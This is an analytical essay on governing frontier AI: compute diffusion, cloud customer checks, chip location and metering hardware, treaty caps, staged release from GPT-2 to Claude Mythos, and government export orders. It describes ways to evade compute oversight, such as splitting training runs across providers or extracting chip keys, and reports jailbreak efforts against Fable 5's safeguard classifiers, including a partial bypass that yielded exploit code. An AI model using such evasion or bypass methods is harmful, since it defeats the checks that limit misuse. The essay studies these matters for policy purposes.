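Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why small developers may not soon catch up with large ones even if the same capability gets cheaper every year. In their model, a developer that invests *i* dollars gets performance *p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)), where *f*ₕ converts dollars into operations and *f*ₐ converts operations into performance. Both functions improve with time.

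One consequence is an access effect, in which more developers can afford any given level of performance. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The other consequence is a performance effect, in which every developer, including the one that spends most, gets better performance for the same money. By the time a smaller company can afford last year's best model, the leader has used the same improvements to train a better one. The largest investors would therefore keep finding new capabilities first, including dangerous ones, while older capabilities spread to other developers.

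A rough calculation suggests that the United States leads China by less in AI capability than in chips. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the American lead in AI compute at about nine to one. If capability depended only on compute and both countries used the same methods, China would reach today's American frontier once those methods became nine times as efficient. That would take about 15 months if efficiency rose sixfold a year, or two years if it rose threefold. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. At sixfold a year, a six-month lead corresponds to a compute advantage of about 2.4 to one. National totals are a crude guide to single training runs, since American companies also use their chips to serve customers and run experiments. Chinese developers can learn from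 American models as well as from their own research.

The basic model assumes that everyone gets each improvement at once, which has become less accurate. OpenAI described GPT-2's design and data in 2019 but published almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. According to Pilz and colleagues, GPT-4 was the first model whose training exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP. If training compute had kept doubling every six months, as it had historically, the largest runs would have grown 64-fold in three years, but most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than ten times as much compute as GPT-4. Anthropic evidently has methods that substitute for a great deal of hardware, and it keeps its lead for as long as others lack them. But employees change companies, other researchers make the same discoveries, and a follower that learns a method can use it without buying more chips.

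The risk of misuse depends more on how many people can reach a dangerous level of capability than on who is ahead. Pilz and colleagues think the leaders' better models could help defend software against attacks that use weaker ones. They are less hopeful about biology, where even a very good protein model might not yield a cure for a toxin designed with a worse one. Leaders also lose their advantage where performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and further investment barely improved accuracy.

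### Customer checks by cloud providers

A developer without its own data centre has to rent one, which puts cloud companies in a good position to notice large training runs. For billing, they already record how many chips each customer uses, for how long, and how those chips are connected. Ansari rated 20 hardware-related mechanisms for governing AI on a four-point scale from "deployable now" to "speculative", and rated the use of these records "deployable now".

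Under know-your-customer checks, modelled on those in banking, cloud providers would also find out who the customer is, who owns it and what the work is for. Egan and Heim, whom Ansari cites, propose that providers add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning when the total reaches set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's code or data. A provider that finds a violation can suspend the account. The 2023 American order required some checks on foreign customers, and the November 2026 rule on remote access gives data centres a new reason to identify their customers.

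Technical records can help catch a customer who lies about what they are using cloud computing for. Classifiers using data on power use, network traffic and chip activity have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. But the customers in that data were not trying to hide anything, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers on workloads designed to look like something else.

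The easiest way to evade customer checks is to split the work between providers, much as money launderers split deposits to stay below a bank's reporting limit. An analysis by the think tank RAND found that the training of BLOOM, an open-weight language model that took 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP, could in theory be disguised as 58 separate runs of 10²² FLOP each. Providers would have to share information to detect this. Ansari rates customer checks as near-term mainly because of this need for coordination. Even a well-coordinated system would miss developers who own their data centres, as several of the largest do, and customers who move to a country that does not take part.

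Electricity use gives some information about privately owned data centres. A utility would notice a 20,000-chip cluster drawing 25 megawatts, and infrared cameras can detect the heat from an undeclared site. But training the language model BLOOM used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of only 150 kilowatts, which would be harder to notice. Ansari found no published estimate of how often such monitoring would mistake climate simulation or other heavy computing for AI training.

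### Verifying where a chip is

Location checks are meant to catch smuggling. A trusted server sends a chip a cryptographic challenge, the chip signs a reply with a key stored inside it, and the server measures the delay. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds cannot be more than 1,500 kilometres away. Replies to several servers narrow down the chip's location. A smuggler can delay a reply to make a chip seem farther from a server, but cannot make it seem nearer.

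Locating chips this way is fairly cheap. Brass and Aarne, whose study Ansari relies on, estimated that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. The H100 already has much of the security hardware needed. Ansari rates the software version as near-term, and Nvidia's plan to require some foreign cloud customers to use location software suggests that it is close to wide use. A version that could resist tampering by an owner with a laboratory needs more research, because anyone who extracted the chip's key could have another device reply in its place.

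An owner can also disconnect the chip or refuse the software update. If the chip doesn't reply to a location check, officials have reason to investigate but don't know where it has gone. Even a correct location doesn't show who is using the chip or for what, so a Malaysian data centre that rents its chips to a Chinese developer would pass every location check.

### Hardware that meters or limits training

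The most direct way to enforce a compute limit would be to build chips that count their own operations and stop at the limit. H100s already contain counters that help engineers find faults and improve performance. Ansari considers them the cheapest basis for a meter but also the weakest, because their designers did not intend them to stop owners from changing the count.

With offline licensing, each chip has a budget of operations, and its owner must get a new signed licence when the budget runs out. A chip without a valid licence might slow to 1% of its normal speed. Intel already sells some processor features through a similar system. Al Ramiah and colleagues believe chipmakers could add licensing to existing chips through a firmware update within a year, but they rate its resistance to tampering as low.

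Two designs aim for stronger protection. Petrie proposes scattering 10,000 tiny security blocks across a chip, each controlling an essential piece of its logic. At 40,000 transistors each, the blocks would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. Ansari doubts that blocks so small could also resist attacks that read secrets from a chip's power use. The other design, FlexHEG, seals the chip in a tamper-resistant box with a second processor that inspects everything going in and out.

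Measuring each chip's computing separately would not be enough, because a developer could divide a large run among many chips that each stay within their limits. Under the FlexHEG proposal, each processor would attach a receipt to its results showing how much computing went into them. The next processor would add its own work and pass the receipt on, so the final weights would carry a total for the whole run. No one has yet built a working version of either design.

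A related proposal would limit how fast chips can communicate, so that nobody can join thousands of them into one cluster. Ansari rates a limit built into the chip as speculative, and such limits are becoming less useful as training methods change. Researchers at Google DeepMind have trained models across separate sites with about a hundredth of the usual communication between chips, and start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections on different continents. It remains unclear whether models trained this way can keep up with the most advanced ones.

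How secure the hardware must be depends on whom it has to stop. A company trying to avoid paperwork would mostly look for flaws in software. A state could open a chip in a laboratory and rewire it, but could not plausibly do that to thousands of chips. Ansari therefore worries more about states planting a weakness at the factory, and suggests making tampering detectable rather than impossible, as nuclear inspectors do with seals.

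Even so, metering hardware is years away. Aarne and colleagues estimated that chipmakers would need between 18 months and four years to develop it, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If work began now, enough chips would be in use between about mid-2032 and late 2034. Ansari expects that by some time between 2032 and 2036, chipmaking may have spread too widely for a few governments to impose a design on everyone.

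### Proposals for an international cap

Al Ramiah and colleagues, one of whom belongs to the campaign group PauseAI, propose combining most of these tools into a "Compute Pause Button". They want to make training above a set threshold physically difficult everywhere, not just illegal. Chips would enforce limits on their own use, an international registry would track them from factory to owner, and cloud providers would check customers. Export controls and production quotas would limit supply. They give 10²⁵ FLOP as an example of an initial threshold, which a panel of experts would lower whenever a developer matched earlier performance with less compute.

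According to the proposal, sealed hardware needs several more years of research, and owners might forge licences or split a training run into pieces that look unrelated. Model locking would encrypt weights during training so that nobody could use them elsewhere without approval. This could make a stolen copy useless, but it would not stop the developer from misusing the model on its own machines.

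Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a much stricter draft treaty in November 2025. They think it could take decades to learn how to make superintelligence (AI far better than people at every intellectual task) safe, and they want to prevent anyone from building it until researchers know how. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the ban would cover new models trained with less compute than some that anyone can already download, although people could continue to use existing models.

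Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. At 400 trillion useful operations a second each, 16 chips would take 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP and about five years to reach 10²⁴. An unmonitored group could therefore train small models but would need years to exceed the ban.

Rising training efficiency would soon weaken that limit. If efficiency tripled each year, five chips could do the work of 16 after one year, and two chips could do it after two years. If it rose sixfold each year, a single chip would be enough before the end of the second year. Scher and colleagues warn that regulators would eventually have to monitor home computers, which they consider undesirable and perhaps impossible. Their draft would therefore also restrict research into better training methods.

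Restricting research into new AI methods looks harder to verify than capping compute. Inspectors would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and check that monitored runs used only approved methods. The paper argues that this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. But a new method can start as an idea on paper and still have a large effect. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for a given performance by an estimated factor of 7.2.

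Counting chips would be difficult too. Governments would first have to find the ones that already exist, and Scher and colleagues do not think voluntary declarations would suffice, because the United States and China would each suspect the other of hiding chips. Inspectors would need physical access to data centres at first. Ansari rates such inspections as deployable now, but they take many people and do not provide continuous monitoring. A country that openly left the treaty would still have its chips and could resume training quickly. Scher and colleagues considered destroying existing chips, which would lengthen the warning to perhaps a decade, but decided against it so that people could keep using today's models.

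Kaplan's disclosure has made some supporters of international limits less confident. Plan A, another proposal for a managed slowdown, would make advances in algorithms public on the assumption that inspectors could monitor every cluster large enough to exploit them. backslashN argues that if frontier models need less than 10²⁶ FLOP, unmonitored clusters may become dangerous much sooner than the plan allows for. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the most dangerous capabilities require, and guessed that matching one of Anthropic's strongest models would still take about 10²⁶ FLOP with the latest methods. A run of that size would occupy 20,000 H100s for nearly five months, which would be hard to hide. After a tenfold gain in efficiency, 2,000 chips could achieve the same result in the same time, drawing about 2.5 megawatts, excluding cooling.

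A limit on how companies divide their compute would depend less on the size of any single training run. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies use no more than 15% of their compute to make models more capable, and that independent auditors verify what the companies use their chips for. They roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay a runaway acceleration of AI research by a year. Auditors would have to separate capabilities research from safety research, and a company under pressure to compete would have good reason to label its capabilities research as safety.

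## Staged release and vetted access run by developers

Chip controls and compute limits apply before a model exists. Once a model is trained, its developer usually decides who may use it. In a staged release, the developer gradually makes the model available to more people or releases stronger versions. Under vetted access, only people or organisations the developer has approved can use the model, or use it with fewer safeguards. OpenAI tried staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that now looks weak. Since April 2026 Anthropic has combined the two methods for Claude Mythos, which finds and exploits flaws in widely used software.

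### GPT-2 and the first staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. It could write coherent paragraphs on many subjects. OpenAI did not publish the full model because of "concerns about malicious applications" (*Better language models and their implications*, 2019), chiefly disinformation that is cheap to produce. Instead it published a version with 124 million weights. It released versions with 355 million and 774 million weights in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

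According to OpenAI's report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the gaps between GPT-2 releases gave researchers time to study the risks of each model size. OpenAI also shared the full model with four universities and institutes before releasing it. In a study by Cornell researchers, 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, though a person had selected some of the GPT-2 samples beforehand. A later Cornell survey rated the credibility of the three larger versions, in order of size, at 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10. OpenAI cited the small increase between the last two as a reason to release the full model.

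Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text, but it had estimated in August that a useful detector would need at least 99.9% accuracy. OpenAI released the model anyway, noting that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

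By then, withholding GPT-2 achieved little. OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated it by August, and Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion weights. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University with no prior experience of language modelling, reproduced the full model by adapting the code of a similar model called GROVER. Google provided the computers for training, which would have cost about $50,000 to rent. Their copy predicted text about as well as OpenAI's model on most test datasets, and they published its weights before OpenAI released its own.

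Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, in *OpenGPT-2*, argued that delaying a release works only if the model is hard to replicate. They also thought publishing would help defenders, because large language models were the best available tools for detecting machine-written text. OpenAI had also kept its training data private, so the Brown graduate students assembled a substitute. In 2023 people were still downloading that dataset nearly 500,000 times a month, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

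OpenAI acknowledged that others had released larger language models before November, but it finished its original schedule to give later developers a complete example of a staged release. It concluded that coordination between developers was difficult but possible, since Hugging Face and the makers of GROVER had also held back their largest models. It expected staged release and sharing with selected partners to become a foundation of responsible publication. But the lack of misuse is weak evidence that the delay worked. People who wanted a similar model could get one before the delay ended, so GPT-2 may have been of little use to them.

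Some observers objected to the publicity more than to the delay. Oren Etzioni, whose Allen Institute for AI helped build GROVER, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, replied in effect that the field would need precedents for handling dangerous research and had to start creating them.

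### From staged release to structured access

A developer that releases a model's weights in stages eventually gives up control of it. In 2020, OpenAI instead offered access to GPT-3 through an API. Toby Shevlane, a researcher on AI governance, later named this approach structured access. The interface limits what people can do with the model and how much they can learn about its workings, and the developer can set different limits for different users.

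Irene Solaiman, who had worked on the GPT-2 release at OpenAI, set out a scale with six levels of access in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023):

1. Fully closed, with no access for outsiders
2. Gradual or staged release
3. Hosted access through the developer's own website or app
4. Access through an API, sometimes with the option to fine-tune the model
5. Downloadable weights
6. Fully open, with the training data and code published too

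At each level up the scale, outsiders can study and adapt a model more freely, and the developer has less power to stop misuse. A model can move up the scale without its developer's consent. Stability AI, a British company, first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service in 2022 and planned to publish the weights later, but someone leaked them 12 days after the hosted release. Solaiman notes that serious research on a model's social effects takes at least several weeks, and sometimes years, so the leak cut short the time the stages were meant to provide.

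### What Claude Mythos Preview could do

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. It was a general-purpose model, and its ability to attack software came from its skill at programming. It could find vulnerabilities, flaws that let an attacker misuse a program, and write exploits, the code that takes advantage of them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

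One vulnerability had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in FFmpeg, which many programs use to play video. Automated tests had run that line five million times without detecting it. In the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, Mythos Preview combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into full control of the machine. Anthropic said the model found nearly all the vulnerabilities without human guidance.

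The maintainers had fixed these three flaws before the announcement. For many other flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a string of characters computed from a description of the flaw. The hash does not reveal the description, but once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can check that it matches the hash.

Outside evidence supports the claim that the model was unusually capable. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its simulated cyberattacks. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6.

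### Project Glasswing

Anthropic gave the model to selected defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing, so they could fix flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. Eleven other organisations joined at the launch: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. Participants could use the model to search their own code and open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse.

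Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations, and volunteer maintainers could apply for access through a separate programme.

By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, the two most serious grades. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself and published a more detailed count of what happened to the findings.

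| Serious flaws in open-source software, to 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Assessed by people, mostly at outside security firms | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real flaws | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers as high or critical | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

The model was usually right that a flaw existed but often overrated its severity. Anthropic applied the 62% confirmation rate to all 6,202 and projected nearly 3,900 serious flaws, which assumes those already assessed were typical. Anthropic gave no such breakdown for the partners' 10,000. Maintainers asked to receive some of the 530 reports directly, so these went out without human checking and rely on the model's own ratings.

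Few of the flaws had patches because the model found them faster than people could fix them. A serious bug took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports. Anthropic had yet to disclose another 827 confirmed flaws. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, counted 1,596 reports to maintainers, apparently including less serious flaws, and 97 patches, or about 6%. Both counts come early in the 90 days that maintainers normally get before a flaw becomes public. Companies fixing their own code moved faster. Customers using the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 through a new security product patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks.

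Early access to the model therefore helped open-source software less than one would expect from the number of discoveries. Commey had worried that volunteer maintainers would get a withheld model too late. In this case Anthropic could search their code for them, but many still lacked the time to act on the results.

On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, bringing the total to around 200. They included power, water, healthcare and communications providers. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), each newcomer had to meet the company's security requirements and have code that could cause a catastrophe if successfully attacked. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect over 100 million people. The company declined to name the new members, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos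 Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that they included NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA.

Anthropic thought 200 organisations was far too few, estimating that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need the strongest available tools. It expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards.

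### One model in two forms

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released a successor to Mythos Preview in two versions, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for Glasswing members. Both use the same underlying model but differ in their safeguards.

Separate AI systems called classifiers check requests to Fable 5. If a request appears to involve cyberattacks, biology, chemistry or attempted distillation, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers it and the user gets a notice. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and that Fable 5 performed effectively the same as Mythos 5 in the rest. Mythos 5 lifts the cyber safeguards for approved defenders. Anthropic planned to remove the biology and chemistry safeguards for selected biomedical researchers but keep the cyber ones.

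The design lets a developer sell a dangerous model widely without giving every customer its dangerous abilities. Its success depends on the classifiers. In one set of tests, the classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on cyberattacks, though nobody was trying to evade them. Outside testers then spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a way past the safeguards for almost any request, and found none. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks, and aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can catch attackers before they use them at scale. It keeps all traffic on both models for 30 days, including business customers' traffic, because an attack may be visible only across many requests.

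A week before the launch, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release. It then judged its new safeguards "robust enough". The company did not explain what had changed that week, although it had been improving the safeguards for months and may have been waiting for final tests. Nobody outside the company had to approve the decision. A US government directive soon forced Anthropic to suspend both models temporarily.

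Strict classifiers also block legitimate work. Anthropic initially sent most biology and chemistry requests, including harmless ones, to Opus 4.8 because it was no longer sure that blocking a narrow set of weapons questions was enough. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, described the limits on Fable 5's users as unprecedented. Anthropic later revised the biology safeguards to reduce mistaken blocks substantially, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2*.

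### How developers vet users

Anthropic gradually replaced invitations with applications. In August 2026 it widened access to Mythos 5 and created a $35 million fund of usage credits for open-source developers, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). On 6 October it introduced three access levels and moved Glasswing members to the highest. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the terms.

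| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking suspected flaws | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Authorised test attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
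| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

An individual shows government photo identification, may have to take a live selfie, and describes their security work. An organisation also gives its registration details and declares that it has protections such as multi-factor authentication. For Red Team Access, it must run background checks on staff and show evidence of real security work, such as a professional accreditation or public credit for discovering a flaw. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications for Specialized Access.

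By default, users must let Anthropic retain their data to look for misuse, though some organisations are exempt. At every level of access, Anthropic forbids extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data. A security firm needs separate approval to use the models for clients, who may not send requests to the models or see the raw output. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees a breach of its policies. Rejected applicants may reapply after seven days.

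In six months, access to Mythos models expanded from about 50 organisations to any paying individual who passes an identity check and gives a convincing account of their work. Defense Access keeps more safeguards in place than the higher levels, which limits the harm from a mistaken approval. An identity check is less useful for revealing what an applicant intends than for tracing and excluding someone later caught through monitoring. A reviewer aiming to decide in two days also cannot investigate much.

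OpenAI also divides users into two tiers, through its Daybreak and trusted-access programmes. It vets security researchers and organisations before giving them models that could speed up their defensive work, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Both companies decide who qualifies for the models they sell.

Vetting can fail even when a developer chooses its customers carefully. According to a headline in the trade publication VKTR, an unauthorised group reportedly accessed Anthropic's "most dangerous AI", evidently Mythos Preview, within days of its launch. Each account held by an approved organisation's employees, contractors or suppliers gives outsiders another possible way in. If the group reached only the hosted model, Anthropic could cut off its access, whereas Stability AI could not recover its leaked weights.

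### What holding Mythos back cost

Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but sold none to the general public until June. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on 21 October that by waiting, "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead." He was replying to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who had criticised Anthropic's response to a row over a leaked AI safety bill. Amodei listed the delay among nine decisions that he described as commercially costly but good for safety.

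Amodei had an interest in making the sacrifice look large, and gave no figure for lost sales. Safety may not have been the only reason for the wait. When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic planned to keep it in ordinary subscriptions for only two weeks, then remove it until the company had enough computing capacity, so an earlier release might have been small. Anthropic could also use Mythos in its own work throughout the four months. It mainly gave up time when it could have sold a better model than its competitors had. That time was limited, since by October Anthropic was saying that China's GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software.

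Anthropic had made a similar choice before. It had an early version of Claude in 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, but held it back for fear of starting an arms race. It released Claude in March 2023. In an interview reported in NDTV's *Claude 1 Existed Before ChatGPT*, Amodei said that the world probably gained a few months and that Anthropic "probably ceded the lead on consumer AI". If so, one company's restraint delayed the race only until another company was ready to release, and put the company that waited at a disadvantage.

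### Choosing winners and advertising danger

A developer that decides who gets a powerful model can help some companies at the expense of others. Axios called Anthropic and OpenAI "kingmakers" and reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products, had the model from the start, while smaller competitors had to wait. Two other launch partners, Amazon and Google, are large investors in Anthropic.

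The selection is defensible. A flaw in an Apple, Google or Microsoft operating system can expose a very large number of people, so Anthropic would probably have started with many of the same companies if it had considered only security. But outsiders cannot check how consistently it applied its criteria to later entrants, because it hasn't published their names or said whom it rejected.

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) recommended that a neutral "staged release board", rather than the developer, decide who gets early access. Researchers who depend on a developer for access may hesitate to publish unflattering results, and a board would remove that pressure. The board could also admit people the developer would not think to invite. Anthropic wrote in April that an independent body might be the ideal home for large cybersecurity projects in the medium term. Its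 October programme involves the US government in the highest level of access but leaves the other decisions with the company.

Critics have also suspected developers of exaggerating danger since GPT-2. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued in 2019 that OpenAI could have handled the release much better, whether or not it was right to withhold the model. EFF objected to hints of danger without supporting evidence. Anthropic also has an incentive to exaggerate, because calling a model too dangerous to release advertises how capable it is. But Anthropic has offered much more evidence than OpenAI did. Maintainers repaired the flaws it described, Mozilla counted its own fixes, and a government institute ran its own tests. Those results show that Mythos Preview was good at finding and exploiting flaws. It is harder to establish how much damage an earlier public release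 would have done, and Anthropic's customers cannot test this.

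## Government control over who may use a model

Until June 2026, American developers decided for themselves when to release a model and who could use it. Anthropic and OpenAI let the National Institute of Standards and Technology test their major new models before and after launch, but not every leading company had such an agreement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That summer the federal government made Anthropic withdraw its two strongest models and had OpenAI limit its newest one to about 20 customers. It also finalised a confidential framework for reviewing future models.

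### Executive Order 14409

Mythos Preview's ability to find software flaws prompted the White House to speed up its work on AI policy. Officials debated whether to require government approval of new AI systems, and one draft of the resulting order allowed 90 days for each review, according to Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence*. President Trump called off a signing in late May because he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and feared it would hurt the United States in its competition with China. The version he signed on 2 June makes review voluntary and limits it to 30 days.

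The text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to devise classified tests of AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic spying and protects government systems, decides whether a model is above the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The threshold concerns only cyber capabilities, so the ability to help someone make a biological weapon would not by itself qualify a model.

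The agencies also had to design a framework for cooperating with developers. A developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to it, and help choose the "trusted partners" who will receive it early. The order counts the 30 days back from release to these partners, not from public release as news reports often said, so the public may have to wait longer.

According to the order, nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or clearance for releasing a model. This limits only what officials can do under that section, although the White House has since cited it as a bar on licensing. Another clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

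### The export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On the evening of Friday 12 June, three days after releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model in the United States or abroad. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

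Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties for disobedience, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never before used its power to impose interim controls.

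It is doubtful that either provision covers the use of a hosted model, because someone who uses Fable 5 never sees its weights or code. American rules treat giving technology to a foreigner in the country as a "deemed export", but only if the technology is released to that person. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security decided in 2016 that "potential access" is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. The department could reply that users can distil a model from its answers, but the rules do not count sharing a program's machine-readable form as a deemed export, even though engineers can, with difficulty, reconstruct the source code from it.

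The letter was also much broader than the risk it cited. The military-intelligence rule applies to named countries, while the letter covered foreigners of every nationality. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its authority. The government lifted the controls a week later, which may leave the question of authority unsettled. That question also affects the November 2026 rule on renting chips to Chinese companies, which likewise treats remote access as within the department's control.

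### Whether the security concern justified the order

The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in hostile countries might use the models.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could also write the demonstration, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting its position. According to SC Media, Facebook's former security chief Alex Stamos led the letter, which described Mythos-class models as "quite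 good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. The signatories thought the bypass had allowed only the kind of code review that defenders do every day.

Cybersecurity Dive reported that the signatories also argued the order had "taken the best models away from defenders". Approved defenders in the United States lost access to Mythos 5 along with everyone else. Some signatories worked for companies with a stake in the matter, such as Nvidia, a Project Glasswing partner.

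Officials who heard of a partial bypass within days of Fable 5's launch could reasonably doubt that its other safeguards would hold, and Anthropic itself expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak for models like it. This was a better reason for concern than the particular flaws that Amazon's researchers found. But officials had tested the model before its release and, according to a person close to Anthropic, approved it. The remedy also fitted the concern poorly, because if Anthropic had been able to separate users by nationality, an American criminal could have kept access while a Canadian hospital lost it.

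Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already bad. Earlier in 2026 the company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist. Outsiders therefore had reason to wonder whether the order was partly punishment. That seemed less likely after the government also restricted OpenAI's new model, though by request rather than by order.

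### GPT-5.6 and the first trusted partners

In late June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved. It was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to limit a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). A source told Axios that the government intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. Lutnick wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

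OpenAI's own results gave some support to that comparison. On ExploitBench, which tests skill at exploiting software flaws, Sol, the strongest version of GPT-5.6, was competitive with Mythos Preview while producing about a third as much text. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that in tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found flaws and some components of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack by itself.

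OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for a month and expected it might have to stagger the release. It did not expect the government to approve customers one by one, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). About 20 companies received access on 26 June. Axios reported that the government had approved these companies, but OpenAI said only that it had told the government about their participation.

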